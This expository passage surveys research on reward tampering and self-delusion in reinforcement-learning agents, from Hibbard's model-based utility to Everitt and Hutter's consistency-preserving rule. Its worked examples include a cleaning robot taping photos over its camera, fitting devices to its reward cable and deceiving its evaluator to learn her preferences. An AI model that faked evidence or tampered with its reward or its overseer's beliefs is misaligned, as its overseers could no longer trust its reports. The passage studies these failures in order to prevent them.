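Everitt and colleagues show that a function of this kind exists whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions based on the history reliably does the task. The function can reward the agent only as long as its history matches that rule. In one of their grid worlds, this means rewarding the agent only if it takes one step up, then one to the right, and then stops. Any attempt to fake an observation breaks the sequence and loses the reward. But a designer who already knew the right sequence could program it directly, and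 Everitt and colleagues call the solution "perhaps impractical". A designer needs a function that detects when the task is done and leaves the agent to work out how to do it.

Such a function is much harder to write because it needs, in effect, a model of the room. The robot's actions are motor commands, and the same arm movement might tape up a photograph or wipe dust off the lens. To tell them apart, the function has to infer from earlier images what the robot was holding. It also has to cover indirect methods, such as opening a window so that the wind blows a curtain in front of the camera.

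### Hibbard's model-based utility

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gives the agent a model of the world and calculates utility from it. He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges them to be reasonably happy. If he watches a film in the evening, it changes his model of a make-believe world but not his beliefs about the dogs.

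The agent first infers a model from its history h. Unlike AIXI, it settles on a single program m, which can include chance. It chooses the program with the highest value of P(h | m) × ρ(m), where ρ(m) is the prior weight. The agent then calculates

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, m) × u(h, z),

where z is a possible sequence of internal states of the model, such as the condition of the floor on each evening. In words, the agent works out how valuable the history would be for each way the world might have been, and averages the results according to how probable each one is.

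In the robot's model, taping the photograph over the lens leaves the floor uncleaned. The image of a clean floor is no evidence about the real one, so the plan scores 0. The table gives the expected total for each plan under the four combinations of the two changes, assuming the robot's model is correct.

| Function the robot applies | What the function takes as input | Clean | Rewrite the file | Tape up the photograph |
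|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the file at the time | Images | 24 | 30,000 | 28.5 |
| The present one | Images | 24 | 0 | 28.5 |
| The one in the file at the time | Modelled floor | 24 | 30,000 | 0 |
| The present one | Modelled floor | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Hibbard's agent corresponds to the last row. He proves separately that an agent that can modify itself will not choose to change its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, that its discount rate is constant, and that the environment can neither read nor alter its program. The proof also applies to agents that value images, because it depends on the agent judging the change by its present utility function, whatever that function takes as input.

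### A worked example

Hibbard argues for his approach with two small environments. The simpler one has three variables, each either true or false. Two of them, r and v, form a clock that repeats every four steps. The third, s, takes a new random value once per cycle and otherwise stays the same. The agent's observation o normally equals s.

At each step the agent sets three switches, a, b and c. It uses a to guess what s will be at the next step. Setting b to true turns on a delusion box, which makes o show the value the agent chose with c. The utility is 1 if the previous guess matches s and 0 otherwise.

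The agent begins with a training period in which it aims only to learn how the environment works. Suppose it sees o change to true, uses the box to make o false for a step or two, then turns the box off and sees that o is true again. Something other than o must have stored that value, so the model needs a separate variable for s. In this case, the agent learns to distinguish its observations from the world by experimenting with the box.

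After training, an agent that watches s can guess correctly at three steps out of four. At the fourth, s takes a new random value, and the guess has an even chance of being right. Its average utility is (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent does better with the box off, because if it leaves the box on permanently, it cannot follow s and its average falls to 0.5. If the utility had depended on whether the guess matched o, the agent could have turned on the box, set c equal to its last guess and scored 1 at every step.

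The calculation shows only that the agent will not use the box all the time. The agent needs to see s only once per cycle, when the new value appears, so it could turn on the box for the other three steps and lose nothing. Hibbard mentions an extreme case, a deterministic environment in which an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking and so has no reason to keep its view clear. It gains nothing from the box either, but its indifference could matter if an evaluator relied on the same camera.

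In Hibbard's other example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent never observes directly. The agent infers this variable from two it can see, and has to keep watching because the pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step.

### What Hibbard assumes

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function cannot refer to the agent's internal variable for s, which does not exist yet. Instead, the function contains a description, "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent looks for something in its finished model that matches. For a real agent, Hibbard suggests a goal such as keeping a particular person, John Smith, healthy, with text, pictures and recordings to identify him. He assumes that algorithms for this matching exist and does not discuss how they would work.

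If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent either fails or keeps learning to look for something that does. The description may also fit more than one thing. Hibbard accepts that his approach cannot work if the designer knows nothing about the environment, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions. He says he has demonstrated the approach with examples and has not proved that some broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. Even in the examples, he claims only that the agent is very likely to learn the right model, because a run of coincidences could mislead it.

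### Tampering with the inputs of a reward function

Everitt and colleagues try to describe more generally when the approach works. They distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs, and treat the delusion box as an example of input tampering. Another example is a self-driving car that stops driving because it has found a bug in its GPS receiver that it can use to appear to be at its destination.

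An agent changes what its camera shows every time it turns its head, so the definition of input tampering has to allow for some variation. Under this definition, an agent tampers with its input when it takes the relationship between the image and the task-relevant part of the world outside the range the designer intended.

One way to find out whether an agent has a motive to tamper is to draw its situation as a causal diagram and follow the arrows from its actions to its reward. For the cleaning robot, one path runs through the floor and another through how the image depends on the floor. An agent whose diagram has no path of the second kind has no motive to tamper with its inputs. If there is such a path, the agent may have a motive, but the diagram alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

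Another version of the grid world illustrates the second path. In it, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and gets a reward for each diamond it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile, like a small picture taped to part of the lens. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The best plan for an ordinary agent is to collect four fakes and walk to the goal area.

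One remedy they consider is a slight variant of Hibbard's. The reward function takes the agent's belief state, a summary of the history that the agent uses to predict what it will observe. Observations then matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate. For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose one model represents "90% sure that the floor is clean" as (0.9, 0.1) and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from the first model to the second, the same reward function would reward it for a dirty floor.

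An agent could exploit this by altering its own model. To prevent that, Everitt and colleagues have the agent judge its plans with its present model as well as its present reward function. If the agent also plans as if it would always keep that model, it has no motive to change it. Even then, the agent may find belief states that the reward function evaluates incorrectly.

The observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether the agent has done the task. In the grid world, the agent sees the real diamonds at the start and can remove the fake ones later, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict its observations. If a photograph could never come off the lens, keeping track of the floor would no longer help a model trained only to predict images.

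### When the model is wrong

A robot that chooses plans by whether its model predicts a clean floor will exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose it learned its model in a flat where people closed a room's door only after cleaning the room. The model might predict that closing a door gives a 99% chance that the floor behind it is clean. Cleaning works only 80% of the time, so the robot would close doors instead, even though it is pursuing the right goal and has not faked any images.

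Hibbard lets his agent keep learning after the training period, and this robot would discover its mistake if it opened a door and looked inside. But a robot that is already 99% sure has little reason to check. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a more deliberate kind of failure. One part of an agent tries to form accurate beliefs, and another part uses those beliefs to see how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first, which would amount to a delusion box inside the agent. They concede that treating the parts of an agent as separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic. Still, the scenario is a reason not to assume that beliefs are safe from manipulation merely because they are internal.

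### When the pointer is wrong

Even with a perfect model, the agent has to know which part of it the goal refers to. *The Pointers Problem*, a post about a simplified human whose values depend on unobserved variables in a model of the world, argues that the difficult part is these "pointers" rather than the values. The robot's model might describe the floor in terms of fibres and grains of dust, and may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to what its owner means by "clean".

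Demski considers having the system learn the connection from labelled examples. The system builds its model by trying to predict its observations, and separately learns to classify states of the model as successes or failures. This has advantages over classifying images. Such a system might well reject an unfamiliar trick for the right reason, which is that the plan does not involve building a bridge. If the model changes, the system can relearn the classification from the same examples.

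The problem is that the labels are also part of the world, so the model can represent them. Suppose a person labels 1,000 recorded rooms as clean or dirty and gets 10 wrong because a rug covers the dirt. One hypothesis is that "clean" means a floor without dirt, and that the person makes mistakes 1% of the time. These exact labels then have a probability of 0.99^990 × 0.01^10, or about 2^−81. Another hypothesis is that "clean" means a recorded room that a person labelled clean, which predicts all 1,000 labels with certainty. Under a prior like AIXI's, the intended hypothesis would have to be at least 81 bits shorter to be more probable.

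If the person had made no mistakes, both hypotheses would fit perfectly and only the prior would distinguish them, as with the clean room and the photograph. Demski points out that no extra example can separate them, because nobody can label the same example both positive and negative. A robot that adopted the wrong hypothesis would try to get rooms recorded as "clean", and it could do so by deceiving the labeller with a photograph.

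Demski tentatively suggests having people judge the hypotheses themselves by classifying invented cases, including some set in worlds where nobody is checking the work. A clean room in such a world would count as clean under the intended hypothesis but not under the other. But people can classify a case only if they understand it, so the system would have to translate its model into terms they could follow, and Demski does not claim to know how to do that.

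## A rule against actions whose rewards are too good to be expected

Hibbard's agent needs a designer who can describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Rewards are easier to provide, because a person only has to say how satisfied she is, but an agent that maximises them has a reason to use a delusion box. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the convenience of rewards without creating this incentive. Their agent uses its rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function over states, and tries to reach states to which that function assigns high utility. They prove that this change makes no difference by itself. To remove the incentive, the agent must also follow a rule that excludes any action whose predicted rewards don't match its beliefs about the goal.

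### From the true state to the reward

The agent takes a single action a, which leads to a state s. An evaluator, whom Everitt and Hutter call the principal, sees the true state and gives it the score ř = u\*(s), where u\* is the utility function the agent has to learn. This score is the inner reward, and the agent never sees it. The agent receives the observed reward

r = dₛ(ř).

The self-delusion function dₛ is part of the state and describes what happens to the score before it reaches the agent. In chess, for example, the principal might be a judge who gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the agent might have altered its sensor to report 1 either way.

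Everitt and Hutter name two types of self-delusion function, dₛ. In a non-delusional state, dₛ is the identity function, so the agent receives the inner reward unchanged. In a state with an "r-self-delusion", dₛ is constant, so the agent receives the same reward r whatever the principal's score. In a simulation, they also used a function that reverses the sign of every reward.

### Why learning from rewards is not enough

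The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, is about what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. The second, C, is about the goal, and gives each candidate utility function u a prior probability C(u). These priors imply a probability C(r | s) for each reward, which is the total prior of the candidates that give state s the value r.

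Ideally the agent would update C on the inner reward. Since it can't see that, it updates on the observed reward, discarding every candidate with u(s) ≠ r and rescaling the rest. The value of an action is then

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s),

where the sum covers all states, rewards and candidates. Like Dewey's agent, this one values each outcome by what it would then believe about the goal.

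But every candidate left after the update gives the state a value of exactly r. The average utility of the state is therefore also r, and V(a) is just the expected reward. An agent that maximises V(a) behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser.

In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose. Both of its candidate functions assign 0 to the neutral position. The first, with a prior of 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the second, with a prior of 1/3, assigns 1 to a loss. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. The first function rules out a reward of 1 for a loss, so the agent expects to conclude that losing was the goal.

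Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, had described the general problem that an agent that learns its values by asking questions may avoid a question, or phrase it to get a different answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, produced such behaviour in a small grid world. An agent could ask either parent whether to become a banker, which was worth 10, or a doctor, which was worth 1. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, and until the agent asked, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right. When both parents would have said "doctor", the trained agent became a banker without asking. It valued this plan at 4.9, but by the parents' standard it earned −0.1, when becoming a doctor would have earned 0.9.

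### The rule

Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency preserving if, for every state s that the agent thinks the action might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

The agent may choose an action only if the rewards it predicts from that action have the same probabilities as those implied by its beliefs about the goal.

Suppose the cleaning robot doesn't know whether its owner wants the floor polished or left matt. One candidate function assigns 1 to a polished floor and 0 to a matt one, the other does the reverse, and each has a prior of 50%. The rating reaches the robot through a cable. The robot could fit a device to the cable, and it predicts a 99% chance of then receiving a 1.

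| Action | Chance of reward 1 that the robot predicts (B) | Chance implied by its beliefs about the goal (C) | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the floor | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Leave it matt | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Polish it and fit the device | 99% | 50% | No |

Without the rule, the robot values the third action at 0.99 and the others at 0.5, so it fits the device. With the rule, it must choose one of the first two and learns from a real rating. If it polishes the floor and gets a 0, it knows that the owner wanted a matt floor. Everitt and Hutter use a more drastic version in their slides, in which the agent is unsure whether people prefer cake or death.

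The rule compares whole distributions, so it also excludes a device that always returns 0. The agent only needs to calculate both probabilities. The rule doesn't require anyone to list the forbidden actions, or to find dₛ inside the agent's model, which may be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

### The theorem

Everitt and Hutter's main theorem is that, for an agent that follows the rule, the value of an action reduces to

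V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

The agent now values states by its current beliefs about the goal rather than by the observed reward, so it gains nothing by changing the reward signal.

The proof is short. For an allowed action, C(r | s) can replace B(r | s) in the original formula. By Bayes' rule,

C(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u),

where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives the state the value r, and 0 otherwise. Each function gives a state exactly one value, so adding up over all rewards leaves C(u). The posterior that the agent expects to have, averaged over the possible rewards, is therefore equal to its prior. If the robot polishes the floor, it will end up either certain that the owner wanted this or certain that she didn't, with equal probability, for an average of 50%. With the device, the average would be 99%.

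This rule is a version of the conservation of expected ethics, a principle from Armstrong's paper. It doesn't stop the agent from learning. Everitt and Hutter compare it to looking in a fridge. The decision to look should not change how likely one thinks milk is to be inside, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

A designer could instead build an agent that maximises the shorter formula directly, updating C(u) after each reward. But its goal would change slightly with every update, so it would have a reason to avoid learning, like the rock-collecting agent that avoided the user. The agent in the theorem evaluates outcomes using the beliefs it will have later, so it does not have this incentive.

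The theorem requires that B and C agree in every non-delusional state and that the agent have at least one allowed action. To show that the agent also learns the right function, Everitt and Hutter assume that nothing distorts the reward unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The agent has no incentive to tamper, so the observed reward equals the inner reward and is sound evidence.

A simulation tested the rule with 20 states, seven reward levels and ten candidate functions. The reward maximiser always chose a state where the reward was fixed at 3, the maximum. The other agent took only actions the rule allowed, and at most settings these led only to non-delusional states. This confirms the algebra, but the designers supplied the agent's beliefs, so the simulation doesn't show that an agent could learn suitable ones.

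### Whose judgement the rule uses

In this model, the agent judges the faked evidence implausible. The principal sees the true state, so q, the evaluator's prior probability of manufactured observations, is irrelevant. The robot notices that it is almost certain to receive a 1 although it has no idea whether the owner likes polished floors. P(DB) has the opposite effect from the one it had for Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser, because the more confident the robot is that the device works, the further its prediction is from 50%.

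An owner who relies on a camera can be deceived, but we can model her mistake as part of dₛ. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that she wants a clean floor and 10% sure that she wants it left dirty. It predicts a 95% chance that putting a photograph over the lens would earn a 1. Its beliefs about the goal imply only a 10% chance of a 1 for a dirty floor, so the rule excludes the photograph. If the owner's q is low, the robot can be more confident that the photograph will work, which widens the gap between the two probabilities.

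### Tampering that the rule allows

The rule does not exclude all tampering. Suppose the device swaps 1s and 0s. When both candidates have a prior of 50%, the chance of a 1 is still 50%, so the rule allows the robot to fit the device. If the owner loves polished floors, the robot will polish the floor, receive a 0, and conclude that she hates them.

The robot has no incentive to do this, but in a one-step problem its only reason not to is the effort. Everitt and Hutter argue that tampering usually takes effort, and that the agent should prefer an informative signal, since altering a signal can't add information. Swapping 1s and 0s doesn't remove information, so only the effort counts against it. They also list a swap as allowed in the chess example with priors of 2/3 and 1/3. That appears to be a mistake, because the swap would change the chance of a 1 after a loss from 1/3 to 2/3.

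A bad prior can cause more serious trouble. If the robot starts out 99% sure that the owner wants a polished floor, polishing it and fitting the device passes the test, even if she wants it matt. In their slides, Everitt and Hutter ask whether the agent would drug people to make them happy forever. They answer that this depends on whether the agent is already fairly certain that such states have high utility, and they say the same about threatening people to get high rewards.

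The candidates may also include a function that values the observed reward itself. Like the hypothesis that "clean" means "recorded as clean", this function fits every reward the agent receives, whether or not the agent has tampered. If this function has most of the weight, the rule may allow the device and the agent will want to use it. Everitt and Hutter show that the problem disappears if every candidate ignores dₛ. But to select such candidates, a designer has to distinguish dₛ from the rest of the state, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

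### Honest actions that the rule excludes

The designer must also make C agree with B. Everitt and Hutter suggest taking a few states known to be non-delusional, such as ones from supervised trials, and solving for the priors that reproduce the rewards the agent predicts there. In their simulation, two well-chosen states were enough for ten candidates. They leave open what to do if no set of priors fits exactly.

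The two sets of beliefs can also come to disagree later. Suppose the robot overhears the owner telling a guest that she loves polished floors. It now predicts a 95% chance of a reward of 1 for polishing, but C changes only in response to rewards and still implies 50%. The rule therefore forbids honest polishing as too good to be expected. It also forbids leaving the floor matt, which has a predicted chance of 5% against C's 50%, so the robot has no allowed action.

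*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extends the test to policies, which are rules for choosing actions over many steps. A policy passes if the agent expects its later beliefs about the goal to match, on average, its present ones. Everitt and Hutter warn that there may be no policy that passes if the agent can predict exactly what it will learn. One remedy is to compare the expected beliefs with those expected under a default policy instead. If the robot's default is to polish the floor without the device, it expects to end up 95% sure that the owner likes polish. Both honest actions lead to the same figure, so they pass, but using the device leads to 99% and fails.

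Another remedy is to give the robot a single set of beliefs, so that the overheard remark changes its predictions and its beliefs about the goal together. The test is then unnecessary, because a Bayesian agent can't expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction, and so every policy passes. But Everitt and Hutter note that full Bayesian reasoning often requires too much computation, and that engineers find it convenient to build systems from separate parts.

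A designer might also relax the rule to let the two probabilities differ by up to five percentage points. The robot could then raise its expected reward by up to 0.05 through tampering, and it would tend to use the whole margin because it looks for the best allowed action. Another possible relaxation, raised as a question in the 2016 paper, is to have the probabilities match on average across states instead of in each one. An example from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues gives a reason for caution. A coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal without changing which side it will play. Its goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win either way, so its average beliefs don't change. But it will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

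Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer the stronger condition that the goal depends only on facts about the environment and not on anything the agent does. They accept that designers must then settle a great deal in advance, since a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly fail the condition.

### After the first reward

The theorem covers one action and one reward. Everitt and Hutter report in their slides that when they ran the agent repeatedly, it usually learned the true function, although it sometimes stopped exploring too early.

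Accidents are a bigger problem when the agent acts more than once. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. Suppose the cleaning robot wanders into the shower by chance and receives a reward of 1. It discards every candidate that assigns a lower value to standing there. From then on, B and C both predict a reward of 1 in the shower, so the rule allows the robot to go back.

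The 2017 paper proves that an agent which uses rewards only as evidence about the true reward can do almost as badly as possible, even if at most two states give false rewards. If 100 states might give false rewards, the agent can lose an average of 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. This is because it learns the reward of each state only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to check a false reading against.

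The proposed remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in other states, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. If at most two states distort reports, and the agent gets reports about the shower in five, at least three are correct and the majority is right. This works for faulty sensors, where the error depends on where the agent is. It doesn't help if the person in the kitchen is mistaken, because she will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent asks.

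## An agent that models what its evaluator believes

A person's mistaken rating can still be informative if the robot knows what she believes. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner sees a photograph of a clean floor, takes it for the real floor and gives a rating of 1. The robot will conclude that she likes dirt if it connects this rating with the dirty floor behind the photograph, but that she likes clean floors if it connects the rating with the floor she thinks she saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting human feedback according to what the evaluator believes happened. The paper applies this idea to the gripper that only appeared to be holding an object. If the people rating it believed that it had grasped the object, their approval is evidence that they value grasping.

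The forum post *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* describes an ideal agent built on a similar idea. The agent doesn't know what its evaluator believes or values, and has to infer both from the rewards. It then tries to bring about the states that the evaluator would value most if it knew the truth. The post conjectures that such an agent would not try to deceive its evaluator.

### How the agent interprets a reward

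The agent and the evaluator see the same history, but neither sees the true state. The agent considers every computable POMDP with a countable number of states, all combined into one "universal" POMDP that contains the others as parts. Uncertainty about how the world works then becomes uncertainty about which state it started in. For example, a robot that doesn't know whether its arm can reach the lens is unsure whether it started in a world where the arm is long enough.

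The agent also assumes that the evaluator has a prior b over starting states and a utility function u over sequences of states, both unknown to the agent. It assumes that the evaluator updates b by Bayes' rule after each action and observation to form a belief about the states the world has passed through. The evaluator then samples a sequence of states from this belief and gives its utility as the reward. For example, an owner who is 90% sure that the floor is clean, and who values a clean floor at 1 and a dirty one at 0, would give a reward of 1 nine times out of ten. The paper acknowledges that people will not really produce rewards this way, because they would have to write down their utility functions and sample from their own beliefs.

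The agent chooses a policy π at the start and follows it up to some horizon m. One can write the value of a policy as

V(π) = Σ w(s₀, b, u) × E[u(s₀, s₁, …, sₘ) | π, s₀, b, u],

where w is the probability that the agent gives to a starting state s₀, a prior b and a utility function u, and E is the expected value. In words, the agent works out how good the true sequence of states would be for each possible world and evaluator, and averages the results. The reward doesn't appear in what the agent adds up.

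This led one commenter to argue at first that the evaluator made no difference. For any particular starting state, prior and utility function, the best policy is the same whatever rewards arrive. The commenter later saw the mistake. The agent can't choose a separate policy for each case, because it doesn't know which case it is in, and the rewards help it find out.

Another commenter gave the example of an agent that can move to any of eleven states, numbered 0 to 10. Both the agent and the evaluator see the number. The evaluator values either every state at its number or every state at minus its number, with equal probability. An agent that ignores the rewards has an expected utility of 0, since the two possibilities cancel out. A better policy is to go to state 5 and look at the reward. If it is positive, the agent then goes to state 10, for a total of 15, and if it is negative, the agent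 goes to state 0, for a total of −5. The expected utility of this policy is 5.

### The argument for honesty

The argument for the conjecture is that the agent's utility depends on the state and not on the reward, so a high reward is useful to it only as evidence. When observations reveal more about the state, rewards reveal more about the utility function. The agent therefore has a reason to give the evaluator observations that reduce the evaluator's uncertainty about the state.

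The example with eleven states shows what the agent loses by hiding its true state. If the agent goes to state 5 but makes the evaluator believe that it is in state 0, the reward will be 0 under both utility functions, so the agent learns nothing and its expected total falls from 5 to 0.

The agent also cannot make its task easier by changing the goal. In its model, the evaluator has had a fixed utility function from the start, so the agent's actions can affect how much it learns about that function but not what the function is. This meets the condition that Armstrong and colleagues preferred, which they call uninfluenceable learning.

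The agent therefore has a reason to keep the evaluator informed only while it has something left to learn. A robot that already knows exactly what its owner wants gains nothing by correcting her mistakes, and might not make the effort. It would also gain nothing by misleading her. The author doesn't offer a proof, but says that no obvious incentive to deceive has yet been found in this construction.

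### Convictions that an agent could exploit

One commenter asked how the agent could deceive an evaluator that sees everything it sees and does. It could do so because the two may interpret their shared history differently. The author points out that a human evaluator has a lifetime of earlier observations, which leave her with beliefs that look to the agent like a strange prior. This prior may contain "oddly specific convictions", one of which might be that she is unlikely to be in a delusion box, where all the observations are manufactured.

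An agent that maximised reward would look for situations that the evaluator had wrongly dismissed as unlikely. It would steer the world into one of them, then produce observations that made the evaluator believe all was well. The author expects the agent in the post to have no particular interest in doing this, and perhaps to avoid it. If the evaluator thinks the world is in a quite different state, the rewards it gives may have little to do with the choices the agent actually faces.

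Asked for a concrete case, the author gave one with seven states:

| State | What the agent and evaluator observe | Utility per step |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A′ | A | 0 |
| A″ | A | 0 |
| B | B | −1 |
| C | C | 10 |
| BC | C | −1 |
| D | D | 0 |

C is the best state. BC looks exactly like C but is as bad as B. The agent can "delude", "attempt", "stay" or "go". The agent is almost certain of the utilities in the table and that the world is in A, where deluding works. It is also almost certain that the evaluator gives A a probability of only 1/9. The evaluator gives the other 8/9 to A″, which differs from A in that deluding has no effect.

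The following transitions are a reconstruction, chosen to reproduce the reported probabilities. Deluding moves the world from A to A′, with no visible change. An attempt from A or A″ leads to B or C with equal probability. An attempt from A′ always leads to BC. Staying leaves the world as it is, and going takes it from B to D.

According to the post, the agent's best policy is to attempt at once, stay forever if it observes C, and go if it does not. Half the time it gets 10 at every step, and half the time it ends up in D with 0, so its long-run average is 5 per step. The evaluator has seen that the agent did not delude, so it knows C is genuine, and the average reward is therefore also 5.

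A reward-maximiser would delude first. The evaluator sees this action, as the owner might see the robot raise its arm to the lens, but considers it probably harmless. Since nothing visible changes, the evaluator now gives a probability of 1/9 to A′ and 8/9 to A″. The agent then attempts, and both of them observe C. This was certain to happen from A′ and had an even chance of happening from A″, so the weights are

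BC: 1/9 × 1 = 1/9
C: 8/9 × 1/2 = 4/9.

Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 1/5 for BC and 4/5 for C, as in the original account. If the agent stays there forever, the reward will be 10 four times in five and −1 otherwise, an average of 7.8 per step, while the true utility is −1 per step.

| Policy | Long-run reward per step | Long-run true utility per step |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt without deluding | 5 | 5 |
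| Delude, then attempt | 7.8 | −1 |

The two kinds of agent have the same information about the evaluator's error, and only the reward-maximiser has a use for it.

### How low the evaluator's probability has to be

The evaluator's 1/9 is an example of q, its prior probability of manufactured observations, and the same calculation works for any other value. After the agent deludes and both observe C, the weight of BC is q and the weight of C is (1 − q)/2. Dividing each by their sum, (1 + q)/2, gives posterior probabilities of 2q/(1 + q) for BC and (1 − q)/(1 + q) for C. The average reward for deluding is then

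10 × (1 − q)/(1 + q) − 2q/(1 + q) = (10 − 12q)/(1 + q).

| q | Average reward for deluding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.78 |
| 1/9 | 7.8 |
| 5/17 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.67 |
| 100% | −1 |

Deluding is better for a reward-maximiser when this exceeds the 5 per step from honesty:

10 − 12q > 5 + 5q, or q < 5/17.

The threshold is about 0.29, so the agent can gain from the box even if the evaluator doesn't consider it absurd. An evaluator that gives the box a one in four chance of working will still reward the agent more for deluding than for an honest attempt, because the honest attempt fails half the time and the faked one always looks like a success.

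Raising q did not change the cleaning robot's choice when its owner saw only the image. In the paper's example, the evaluator also sees the actions and suspects only an agent that has tried to delude, so q can affect the agent's choice.

So far the agent has been sure that the box works. If it gives this a probability p, which here plays the part of P(DB), then deluding followed by an attempt will show C with probability p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2. Otherwise the attempt fails visibly and the agent goes to D. The condition for deluding becomes

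(1 + p)/2 × (10 − 12q)/(1 + q) > 5,

which simplifies to

q < 5p/(11 + 6p).

The right-hand side is again 5/17 for p = 1, about 0.18 for p = 0.5, and about 0.04 for p = 0.1. It is always less than p/2, so the agent never gains by deluding if it and the evaluator agree about the box. To gain, it must consider the box more than 2.2 times as probable as the evaluator does, and 3.4 times as probable when p is 1. The reward-maximiser gains from the gap between P(DB) and q, so a low q is dangerous only if the agent has reason to think the box is more probable.

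The agent in the post doesn't use q to decide. An honest attempt gives it a true utility of 5. If it deludes first, it gets −1 when the box works and 5 when the box does nothing, for an average of 5 − 6p, so the honest attempt is better for every p above zero.

### Faking an image in order to ask a question

The agent in the example already knows the utility function, but an agent that still has to learn it may have a reason to fake observations. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which a human and an assistant share a goal that only the human knows, and neither sees everything. They prove that if the human chooses whatever has the best immediate outcome, the assistant may need to interfere with her observations to find out what she prefers.

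In their games the human acts in the world, whereas the evaluator in the post only gives rewards, but the same motive seems to arise. Suppose the robot could apply a wax that nobody can remove. It thinks the owner is equally likely to value a waxed floor at 1 or at −1 per evening, and it knows she values the floor as it is at 0. Over 30 evenings, waxing straight away and never waxing both have an expected utility of 0. The robot could instead tape a photograph of a waxed floor over the lens for one evening. If the owner is sure the image is genuine, her rating shows whether she likes wax. The robot can then take the photograph down and wax the floor only if she likes wax, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 29 = 14.5.

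The robot would have deceived her because it wanted the floor to be as she likes it. This appears to be a counterexample to the conjecture. The argument for the conjecture assumes that rewards are most useful when the evaluator knows the current state. But the robot often needs to know how she values a state that it has not yet brought about, and the safest way to learn this may be to make her believe that the state already exists. The trick depends on a low q, as it did for the reward-maximiser, because if the owner suspected she was looking at a photograph, her rating would partly reflect her opinion of being shown one.

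Emmons and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the human can tell the assistant her preferences through a separate channel. The robot could then ask about the wax openly. The evaluator in the post can answer only by rating what it believes has happened, so a designer would have to add a separate channel.

Emmons and colleagues find other reasons for a well-meaning assistant to obstruct the human's view. An assistant that knows something the human doesn't may have to give up one piece of information to signal another, and in their experiments this incentive grew with the amount the assistant knew. If the human makes more mistakes when she has complete information, the assistant may also hide some of it to make her decision easier. The evaluator in the post makes no decisions about the world and always applies Bayes' rule correctly, so neither reason applies there directly. The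 second would apply if a real owner gave more erratic ratings when she had more to look at, because the robot learns from her ratings.

### Whether the evaluator should report honestly

The agent assumes the evaluator's rewards are sincere. A commenter asked whether a rational evaluator would want to give sincere rewards, since the agent acts on its own beliefs about the world and the evaluator may disagree with them. The evaluator could do better, in its own judgement, by choosing rewards that led the agent to follow the policy the evaluator preferred.

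Suppose a new cleaning product is worth 1 if it is safe for the floor and −1 if it damages the floor. The robot is 90% sure the product is safe, so it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and uses it. The owner thinks the chance is only 40%, so she expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and would rather the robot left the product alone. If she had deceived the robot about her values by rating earlier damage at −10 instead of −1, it would calculate 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and leave the product alone, as she wants.

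The author agreed with the objection and doubted that a human and an agent would generally have a pair of policies that were each optimal given accurate beliefs about the other. Such pairs exist in the games of Emmons and colleagues, because neither player can improve on the best joint plan by changing only their own policy. But those games have a single probability distribution for the starting state, while the owner and the robot disagree about how the world started. The author didn't consider this a large problem, and thought human evaluators would be wise to report their utility honestly instead of assuming they know something the AI doesn't. This advice is good if the robot's 90% rests on better evidence than the owner's 40%. If the robot is overconfident, the owner is right to want to stop it, although exaggerating her dislike of damage will also distort its later choices.

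### What would count as deception

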